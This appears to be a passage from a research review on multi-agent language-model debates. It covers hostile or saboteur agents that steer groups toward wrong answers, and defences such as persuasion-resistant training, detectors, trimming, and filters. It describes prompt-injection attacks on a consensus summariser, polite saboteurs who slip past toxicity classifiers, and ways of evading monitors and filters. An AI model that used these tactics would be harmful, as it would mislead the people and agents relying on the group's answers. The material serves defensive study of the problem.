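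*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* offers a way to think about the cost. In its model, a discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if agents withhold their dissent at a rate below a critical value:

*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*)

Here γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves towards the right answer, and *a* is the rate at which they come to believe an answer they have stated publicly. If γ is 0.2 and *a* is 0.3, the critical rate is 0.4, so a group that withholds more than 40% of its dissent stays with the wrong majority.

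When a moderator deletes an objection, the other agents lose it just as they would if its author had withheld it, although the author of a deleted objection hasn't publicly endorsed the majority's answer. A strict moderator may also teach agents to keep their disagreements to themselves. The danger is greatest when the rude agent is right.

Rewriting rude messages should lose less information than deleting them, and in the tests with GPT-4o mini it controlled toxicity almost as well, with an average shift of 0.007 compared with 0.003 for deletion. This favours rewriting if it preserves the facts. Researchers could test whether it does by listing the claims in each rude message and counting how many remain in the cleaned version.

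Cleaning creates a different problem when the rude message is false, because the rewrite removes the rudeness and keeps the lie. If agents tend to discount claims from abusive speakers, which nobody has established, the cleaned lie would be more persuasive than the original. A toxicity filter would also miss an adversarial agent that is polite from the start, and might miss one that is merely sarcastic.

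Cleaner language also might not shorten a debate or stop a hostile agent from winning it. Hostile debaters seem to win mainly because they rarely concede, and editing their messages would not change that. Mangold's software would allow a direct test, with a rewriting program placed between the two debaters. The hostile agent would keep its instructions, but its opponent would read only civil versions of the same arguments. Comparing these debates with unedited ones would show whether moderating tone speeds up agreement or makes the hostile agent win less often.

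## Making agents harder to persuade

Instead of moderating what a hostile agent writes or what the others read, a designer can make the other agents concede less readily by putting a number or phrase in the prompt, having them reason before they reply, or training the underlying model. All three methods can help an agent reject false arguments, but they may also lead it to ignore good corrections.

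### The cost of ignoring arguments

Courts face the same problem. Suttle and Lillis (2026), who study models as legal decision tools, write in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge "must be persuadable, but not unduly so". Judges do their job badly if they never change position or always agree with the most convincing advocate.

Suppose an agent answers 100 factual questions about museums and gets 70 right. A colleague then argues for a wrong answer on those 70 and offers a correction on the other 30:

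| Agent | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches 60% of the time, whatever the argument | 42 | 18 | 46 |
| Switches 10% of the time, whatever the argument | 7 | 3 | 66 |
| Switches for 10% of bad arguments and 60% of corrections | 7 | 18 | 81 |

Stubbornness saves the second agent from most of the damage, but it still scores below the 70 it would have had with no discussion. In general:

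final accuracy = *q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*c*

Here *q* is the share of questions the agent gets right at first, *m* is the share of misleading arguments that succeed, and *c* is the share of corrections that succeed. An experiment that measures only *m* can't distinguish an agent that judges arguments well from one that ignores them all.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* measured both. After three rounds of persuasion on knowledge questions, four of its nine models changed their answers this often:

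| Model | Abandoned a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99% |

Llama switched its answer almost every time, whether the argument was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Qwen2 accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o abandoned fewer right answers, so a model can resist falsehoods better without rejecting more corrections. The comparison is rough because the models did not all get the same questions right. All four models are also old.

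Neither *m* nor *c* has a clear meaning on open questions, such as most of those in the hostile debates. Suttle and Lillis instead measure how much a verdict depends on the advocates' skill. They gave models stronger or weaker arguments for each side of 15 appeal cases on which human judges had disagreed. A similar test could show whether a less persuadable debater still responds to the quality of an argument.

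### A score in the prompt

Mangold's prompt gives each debater a "personal persuadability score on a scale from 0 to 1", says that it sticks to its beliefs, and describes its "willingness to be persuaded" in a word as well as a number. But Mangold kept the score at 0.5 in every debate, and Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold do not report varying it either. These studies therefore provide no evidence that lowering the score protects an ordinary agent, or even that the models respond to the number.

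If a lower score did work, it would probably make the debates longer. By the earlier estimate, an ordinary Llama agent facing a hostile one concedes 0.052 times per argument, and the hostile agent 0.034 times. If a lower score reduced the ordinary agent's rate to 0.034, each side would win half the time. The average debate would then last about 15 arguments (1/(0.034 + 0.034)) instead of 12. With Mistral, the average debate would last about 31 arguments instead of 16. The real increase would probably be smaller, because concession rates seem to rise as a debate goes on.

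### Stubborn and open-minded prompts

Wan and colleagues tested verbal instructions in their study of how groups lose facts. One version of the prompt told agents to "readily revise" their views when they met reasonable points. Another told them to prioritise their original viewpoint unless they met "overwhelming evidence". The researchers then measured how divided each group remained, using the entropy of its members' positions:

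*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents holding each position. With natural logarithms, a group of four scores 0.69 when split two against two, 0.56 when split three against one, and 0 when unanimous.

Groups of stubborn agents stayed much more divided than groups with the open-minded or default prompt, but about the same number of facts survived the discussion. This makes sense because the stubborn prompt tells an agent to keep its viewpoint and does not mention its evidence. In the museum discussion, an agent could keep opposing free entry while dropping the figures that supported its case.

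The researchers had also assigned the starting positions, so holding on to one did not make an agent more likely to be right. They ran their false-evidence test separately, without these prompts. Stubborn agents might resist switching sides in that test but still repeat the false story.

### Mixing agreeable and independent debaters

Agents in a group can be given different instructions. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight prompts, ranging from "troublemaker" (level 1) to "peacemaker" (level 8), and tried them in different combinations. The agents debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds.

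The name of level 1 exaggerates its contrast with level 8. The level 1 prompt tells the agent to be accurate and honest even when that means disagreeing, but it does not tell it to cause trouble. The level 8 prompt tells the agent to please the others even at the expense of accuracy. Moving up the scale therefore changes both how agreeable an agent is and how much priority it is supposed to give the truth.

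When two copies of Qwen3-32B answered common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations of prompts, and was lowest when both were prompted to be peacemakers. Without an added prompt, it was 83.6%. The best combination therefore answered three more questions correctly out of about 1,200, a difference that could easily arise by chance when picking the best of 45 results. Accuracy varied more when Qwen was paired with Llama, from 79.0% to 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without an added prompt. On a harder test of general knowledge, the best and worst combinations for these two models differed by 5.9 points.

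Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, but the evidence for this is uneven. One peacemaker with two troublemakers did best in a three-agent group, whereas the best Qwen and Llama pair on the common-sense questions had two troublemakers. The finding that groups of only very agreeable agents do badly is more convincing.

None of these groups contained a hostile agent. An agreeable agent could help an honest group and still be the first to give in to a hostile agent. In the speaking-order experiments, instructing an agent to be less agreeable helped only when that agent was the one most likely to be right.

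Yao and colleagues also found that agents became more inclined to echo one another in later rounds, and they suggest stopping after two or three exchanges. This limit would reduce the advantage of an agent that refuses to concede. If the group had not agreed by then, it would need another way to decide.

### Reasoning before replying

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects how easily a model is persuaded. After a model had answered a question correctly, it read one message arguing for a wrong option and answered again. Some of the models had a reasoning mode that could be switched on or off.

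Reasoning made the reader harder to mislead. It lowered the success rate of wrong arguments by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its message, and by 10.4 points when the persuader also sent its own reasoning. But sending that reasoning raised the persuader's success rate by about 21 points on average. When the persuader reasoned privately, the effect on its success rate ranged from a fall of 8.7 points to a rise of 1.7, depending on the model.

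The quality of the reasoning explains little of the 21-point gain. Zhao and colleagues replaced the persuader's reasoning with other text and compared the results:

| Sent with the message | Arguments that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
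| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding worked almost as well as real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion worked better. Another model's reasoning reduced the success rate, probably because it often contradicted the message.

Suppose a hostile agent and an ordinary one both reason, and the hostile agent includes its reasoning in its messages. If the average effects simply add up, the hostile agent gains 21 points and loses 10 to the ordinary agent's reasoning, a net gain of about 11 points. Giving every agent a reasoning model would therefore not be enough. A designer should also keep the reasoning private and limit the length of messages, so that readers still benefit from their own reasoning and a hostile agent can't win by writing more.

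Reasoning may also make a hostile agent harder to persuade, which would prolong a debate. But Zhao and colleagues tested resistance on factual questions only in models that started with the right answer. If an agent is defending a false factual claim, reasoning might instead lead it to notice the error.

Asking models without a reasoning mode to think step by step made them only slightly harder to persuade. A prompt to check the logic and evidence, and to look for unsupported claims, reduced persuasion more clearly in several models. Zhao and colleagues warn that this prompt can also prevent useful changes of mind, and that a persuader could adapt to it.

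### Training agents to keep their answers

Training has produced the largest improvement. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three ordinary agents debated 400 difficult multiple-choice questions with an adversarial agent that argued for a wrong option. The researchers then used examples of such attacks to train the ordinary agents' model to prefer replies that kept the answer the same agent had given without an attacker present.

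| Ordinary agents | No attack | Main attack | Another team's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.9% | 25.4% | 42.8% |
| Trained | 71.3% | 68.8% | 68.1% |

The main attack lowered the accuracy of untrained agents by 43.5 points, but that of trained agents by only 2.5. Training also worked against an attack that was not used to produce the training examples, and it did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. Filtering incoming messages recovered much less of the lost accuracy.

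Ju and colleagues did not adapt the attacker to the trained agents, so the 68.8% figure measures the defence only against existing attacks. An attacker that could practise against the trained agents might find arguments that still work and do more damage.

The training also rewarded agents for keeping their original answer, whether or not it was right. Untrained agents answered about 31% of the test questions wrongly with no attacker present. If the training questions were similar, some of the preferred replies repeated a mistake. The trained agents' good accuracy without an attacker suggests that this did little harm overall. But that accuracy combines answers that were right from the start with answers that colleagues corrected, so it doesn't show how readily a trained agent accepts a correction.

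### Training agents to accept corrections too

An earlier experiment shows why corrections need to be tested separately. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. Each reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it, so a reply could score well by leading the discussion to the right answer later.

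The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version learned only from cases where an agent should resist, and a balanced version learned equally from cases where it should resist and cases where it should give way. The table shows how often each model ended with the right answer:

| Model | Training | When it should resist | When it should give way |
|---|---|---|---|
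| Mistral 7B | None | 25% | 66% |
| | Resist only | 65% | 22% |
| | Balanced | 53% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27% | 59% |
| | Resist only | 55% | 19% |
| | Balanced | 62% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 55% | 62% |
| | Resist only | 51% | 14% |
| | Balanced | 80% | 69% |

Resist-only training made all three models much worse at accepting corrections. It did not make the largest model more resistant to persuasion, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Balanced training made the large Llama model better at both resisting persuasion and accepting corrections. In Mistral, it doubled resistance but lowered acceptance of corrections by six points.

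*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* supports training agents both to resist misleading persuasion and to accept corrections. On questions about safe behaviour, this balanced training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B under misleading persuasion from 4% to 77%. The researchers report that it also made the model more receptive to corrections, and that neither training for resistance alone nor a prompt asking for caution achieved both.

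Balanced training also helped in discussions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one on trivia questions. Training the larger model raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74%. Most of the benefit came when the larger model answered first and so was the first to face its partner's objections. Without the training, it often abandoned correct answers in that position.

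In the same study, whether a trained 8-billion-parameter model switched answers depended on the probabilities it assigned to its current answer and the proposed one. These two probabilities predicted 96% of its choices, and how confident either message sounded made no significant difference. This is encouraging because a hostile agent often sounds certain, but the result may not apply to contemptuous messages. The model would also still accept a false claim that it rated as plausible.

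No one appears to have tested any of these trained models against a rude opponent. Ju and colleagues' trained agents would suit the comparison of civil and insulting messages proposed earlier, because their resistance to false arguments is already known. Their response to civil corrections would also show whether training had made them too resistant to valid corrections.

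## Detecting the disruptive agent and filtering its messages

Training an agent to resist persuasion changes how it treats every argument, including honest ones. A detector is instead meant to identify the disruptive agent so that the others can ignore its messages or remove it. Openly disruptive agents are fairly easy to find, but polite saboteurs are harder, and the methods that find them also tend to flag honest agents that disagree.

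### What detectors look at

Suppose one agent in the museum discussion secretly wants the group to reach the wrong answer. A detector could look at:

- **Wording:** a toxicity classifier scores each message separately.
- **Behaviour across rounds:** a language model reads the transcript for suspicious patterns, such as an agent that keeps repeating an unsupported claim.
- **Distance from the others:** a program compares the agents' answers and distrusts the one that differs most.

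A less common kind of detector reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) tested one on malicious inputs that copied the format and style of ordinary ones, so the detector could not identify them by their wording. This method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely offer.

A toxicity classifier can't detect a courteous saboteur because it doesn't check whether a message is true. It would not flag the earlier example of a polite message citing a nonexistent museum survey. Lowering the threshold would flag more messages that are blunt but honest, and still miss this one. The classifier can even miss hostility, as it did with the summaries that described a quarrel in neutral words.

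Detectors that follow behaviour do better, but they too detect open disruption more easily than hidden disruption. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a program that rates each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, including honesty and humility. It bases its first ratings on the agent's role and early messages, then updates them as the discussion continues. If the ratings change on average by more than a set amount, the program asks the agent follow-up questions before deciding whether to flag it as disruptive.

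Each group used to test the program consisted of GPT-4o mini agents, one of which was a saboteur. Some saboteurs confidently stated false facts, and others had a narcissistic, manipulative personality. In groups with a central coordinator, the program scored above 89 out of 100 for both types on a measure that combines the share of saboteurs caught with the share of accusations that were correct. When saboteurs appeared cooperative, it caught only 56% to 78% of them. Agents that merely prolonged the discussion were the hardest to catch.

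Removing a detected saboteur raised the group's accuracy by about 10 percentage points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic, but lowered it on programming tasks. Reminding the agent of its proper role raised accuracy on those tasks by 2 to 4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that some tasks benefit from having more agents, so removing one gives up some of that benefit.

### Trimming extreme values

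Computer scientists have long studied how a group can agree when some members cannot be trusted. A participant has a Byzantine fault if it may send anything, whether because it is broken or malicious. The name comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

One defence is trimming. Suppose four agents are trying to agree on a number. An agent at 10 sees that the others are at 9, 11 and 20. It sorts all four values and discards the most extreme one on each side, which leaves 10 and 11, so it moves to their average:

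- with trimming: (10 + 11) / 2 = 10.5
- without trimming: (9 + 10 + 11 + 20) / 4 = 12.5

If the agent at 20 had said 1,000, the plain average would have risen to 257.5, but the trimmed average would still be 10.5. In general, if a group has at most *B* saboteurs, each agent discards the *B* lowest and *B* highest values. Every remaining value lies within the range of the honest agents' values, because at most *B* values can fall above that range and at most *B* below it, and all of those are discarded.

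Trimming has limits even when the answers are numbers. In this round, it also discarded the honest agent's 9. And a group of *N* agents, *B* of them saboteurs, can be guaranteed to reach exact agreement only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1, so a group needs at least four agents to withstand one saboteur.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether trimming helps language models. Fifteen honest agents, all using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The saboteurs tried to split them by pushing some towards high numbers and others towards low ones. A program trimmed the proposals before the honest agents read them, but each agent then chose its own number instead of taking an average.

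In one test, the program always discarded six values from each side, regardless of how many saboteurs there were. The table gives the share of ten trials in which all the honest agents agreed:

| Saboteurs | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

With so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 72% despite the perfect score, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. It also appeared when the researchers varied the randomness of the model's output, with agreement ranging from 0% to 80% without trimming and from 90% to 100% with it.

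The first row shows that trimming also helped honest groups, probably because agents settle on a proposal more easily when they see a narrower range of them. Some of the benefit in the other rows may have the same cause.

The saboteurs were also easy to filter because they aimed for extreme values and did not know about the trimming. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur proposing values within the honest range could evade the trimming. In a separate network where agents heard from only some of the others, honest agents already agreed fairly reliably, and trimming added little.

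Arguments are harder to trim than numbers because they have no natural order. A program can identify the highest and lowest of four numbers, but not of four explanations for why museum visits rose. Agents can also compromise between two numbers, but a compromise between a correct proof and a flawed one is not a better proof. In this experiment, any number was acceptable as long as everyone chose it. When a question has a right answer, the most unusual contribution may be the only correct one. Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans and answers to future work.

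### Filtering arguments by confidence or meaning

To filter arguments, a program first has to turn them into something it can compare. One option is to weight each message by its sender's confidence, but a saboteur can simply claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, instead have each reader judge the messages it receives:

1. Every agent answers the question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1.
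2. It reads the others' answers and rates how likely each is to be correct, ignoring any confidence they claim.
3. Among the answers rated below its own, it discards up to *F* of the lowest, where *F* is the number of unreliable agents the designer expects.
4. It revises its answer using the ones that remain, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose an agent rates its own answer 0.7 and the others 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If *F* is 1, the agent discards only the answer rated 0.2. Unlike trimming, this rule never removes an answer for having a high rating.

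The researchers compared their method with an earlier one that relies on the sender's stated confidence. Each group had seven agents. In the first four tests below, four agents used a stronger model, two used a weaker one, and one was adversarial. In the last, four honest agents faced three adversarial ones. Adversarial agents always claimed full confidence. The middle columns give the share of problems on which the majority of honest agents finished with the right answer, when everyone could read everyone else:

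| Problems | Stronger model | Sender's confidence | Reader's rating | Stronger agents' accuracy, before and after reader rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths | GPT-4o mini | 49% | 78% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 17% | 83% | 83% → 82% |
| Mixed maths (MATH-500) | Qwen3 4B | 47% | 75% | 68% → 72% |
| Olympiad qualifier (AIME 2025) | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0% | 77% | 74% → 67% |
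| University-run contest (HMMT-25) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 93% | 100% → 93% |

The reader's rating was far more reliable in every test. However, the comparison somewhat favours it, because faked confidence exploits the earlier method's main weakness, and no test included a saboteur that wrote to impress the readers.

The last column shows that in four of the five tests, the stronger agents finished slightly less accurate than they started, so they may have been better off working alone. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every contest problem alone but only 93% after the filtered discussion. The weaker agents usually became more accurate, so filtering limited the damage and let some knowledge spread.

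The method also depends on the readers' judgement. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent with a wrong answer may rate correct answers poorly, discard them and stay wrong. Judging answers is probably easier in mathematics, where an agent can check each step, than on a question such as museum funding.

A filter can also compare what the answers mean. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a filter that converts each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. It then selects the answer closest to a large enough subset of the others. If most agents are honest and their answers resemble one another, the selected answer should be close to theirs. The filter withstood every attack in the paper's tests, including ones adapted to it.

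Those agents worked independently and sent their answers to a manager. In a discussion, a saboteur could influence the others' answers before the filter compares them. Such a filter can also rate contradictory answers as similar, as the similarity score in Reza's debates could.

Both trimming and filtering by meaning fail if most of the group is compromised. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that agreement then reinforces the error, and the honest minority is outvoted. It proposes that agents take turns adding to a single line of reasoning, so that an honest agent can correct a mistake before the next agent builds on it. This substantially improved accuracy when the majority was compromised.

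An outside check doesn't depend on what the majority believes. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* combined such checks with reducing trust in unreliable agents and, where necessary, isolating them. In groups of six agents, the rate of unsupported false claims fell from 0.118 to 0.072 and accuracy rose from 81% to 87%. The study is mainly about honest mistakes, so the combination may work less well against deliberate sabotage.

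More capable saboteurs are harder to stop. In the study by Ju and colleagues, filters recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the trained persuader, and a model monitoring the transcript often failed to detect the persuader.

### Protecting a consensus statement

Some groups have a language model summarise everyone's opinions in a joint statement. A participant can try to hijack the statement through prompt injection, by writing text that the model treats as an instruction instead of an opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested a defence using opinions that people in the UK had written about public policy, usually in groups of about five.

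The test replaced one opinion in a group with an injected text and measured the misalignment rate, which is the share of statements whose stance changed between "agree", "disagree" and "ambiguous". Before the defence, statements that should have been ambiguous were the most vulnerable, because a closely divided group gives the model no clear majority to follow. Direct commands changed more statements than emotional appeals did, so the main problem seems to be the model confusing opinions with instructions.

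The defence has three parts, which Gudiño-Rosero added one at a time to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training | 20.2% |

The detector is a reasoning model that replaces suspected injections with the words "Opinion Deleted". A second program reduces each remaining opinion to a stance and a short list of reasons, which removes much of the original wording. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the Llama model to count the stances and apply a majority rule before it writes the statement.

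The detector caught 99.3% of the injected texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions, yet misalignment fell by only about 10 points. Missed injections therefore can't explain most of the remaining changes. Gudiño-Rosero notes that untrained models are poor at the counting the majority rule requires, and the "Opinion Deleted" label may also have confused the model. Much of the later improvement may come from better counting rather than better protection against attackers.

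About a fifth of the statements were still misaligned under the full defence. Even without an attack, the defence changed the stance of about 15% of statements, which Gudiño-Rosero counts as a drawback. Shortening the opinions can also lose nuance or add reasons that their writers never gave. The tests covered only injections that people could read. Attackers can also study a published detector to find ways around it.

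The detector never flagged a genuine opinion, which is encouraging, but it checked for instructions, and ordinary disagreement seldom resembles an instruction. The same check would give no grounds for flagging a participant who politely supported an opinion with an invented survey.

### When an honest dissenter looks like a saboteur

An honest agent that disagrees with everyone else behaves much like a saboteur. Its answer is far from the others', it keeps raising objections, and it may prevent the group from agreeing. If it is right, removing it can leave no agent to correct the group's mistake.

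He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, measured how often lone dissenters are right. Three honest agents from different companies debated 1,754 questions. They ended split two to one on 686, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%). A filter that always discarded the minority answer would therefore have removed the correct one in about a quarter of these splits.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to decide when to overrule the majority. Its inputs include whether the dissenter held its position throughout and whether it offered new evidence. When overruling the majority changed whether the group's answer was correct, it changed the answer from wrong to right 81% of the time. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the classifier's threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions they evaluated. The classifier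 can treat persistence as a sign that the dissenter is right, whereas a detector of disruptive agents might treat it as a sign of sabotage.

Asking another language model to decide is risky. In the same study, a model that read the debates and picked a side did more harm than good. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that on school maths problems where only a minority was right, a model acting as judge chose correctly 6.7% of the time. Examining the evidence at the point where the agents' reasoning diverged raised this to 65%. The judge did better on a set of competition problems, where it scored 73% and the closer examination scored 82%.

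Failure to agree is also weak evidence of sabotage. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 honest agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds, with a success rate of 67% for the larger of the two models tested and 16% for the smaller. A detector that flagged every failure to agree as sabotage would have raised a false alarm in the other 58.4% of runs.

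Warning agents about saboteurs also made agreement harder. With the larger model, groups succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention saboteurs, but in only 59.1% when it said that some might be present. When the researchers added real saboteurs, the saboteurs mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to an invalid number. A general warning may therefore cause some of the same delay as actual saboteurs.

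False alarms matter more when saboteurs are rare. Xie and colleagues' program was wrong in 16% to 25% of its accusations of covert agents, but every discussion in that test contained a saboteur. In the worst case, it caught 60% of the saboteurs and 25% of its accusations were wrong, so over 100 discussions it would correctly accuse 60 saboteurs and wrongly accuse 20 innocent agents.

If only 10 of the 100 discussions contained a saboteur, and the program accused innocent agents at the same rate as before, it would catch 6 saboteurs and accuse about 20 innocent agents, so 77% of the accused would be innocent. This rate of false accusations is realistic, because Ju and colleagues' transcript monitor accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no saboteur.

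Making the response gradual and reversible can limit the harm. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, judges behaviour over a window of 50 rounds, so that a few honest mistakes don't lead to a severe penalty. Agents that seem to be malfunctioning go into quarantine, where they have less influence but can return once repaired. The paper gives an informal argument that this keeps false alarms low, but doesn't measure them. Most of the discussions in these experiments end long before 50 rounds, so a detector would have much less behaviour to judge. Giving a suspected agent's messages less weight, while keeping its evidence available for the others to check, would at least avoid silencing a dissenter who turns out to be right.
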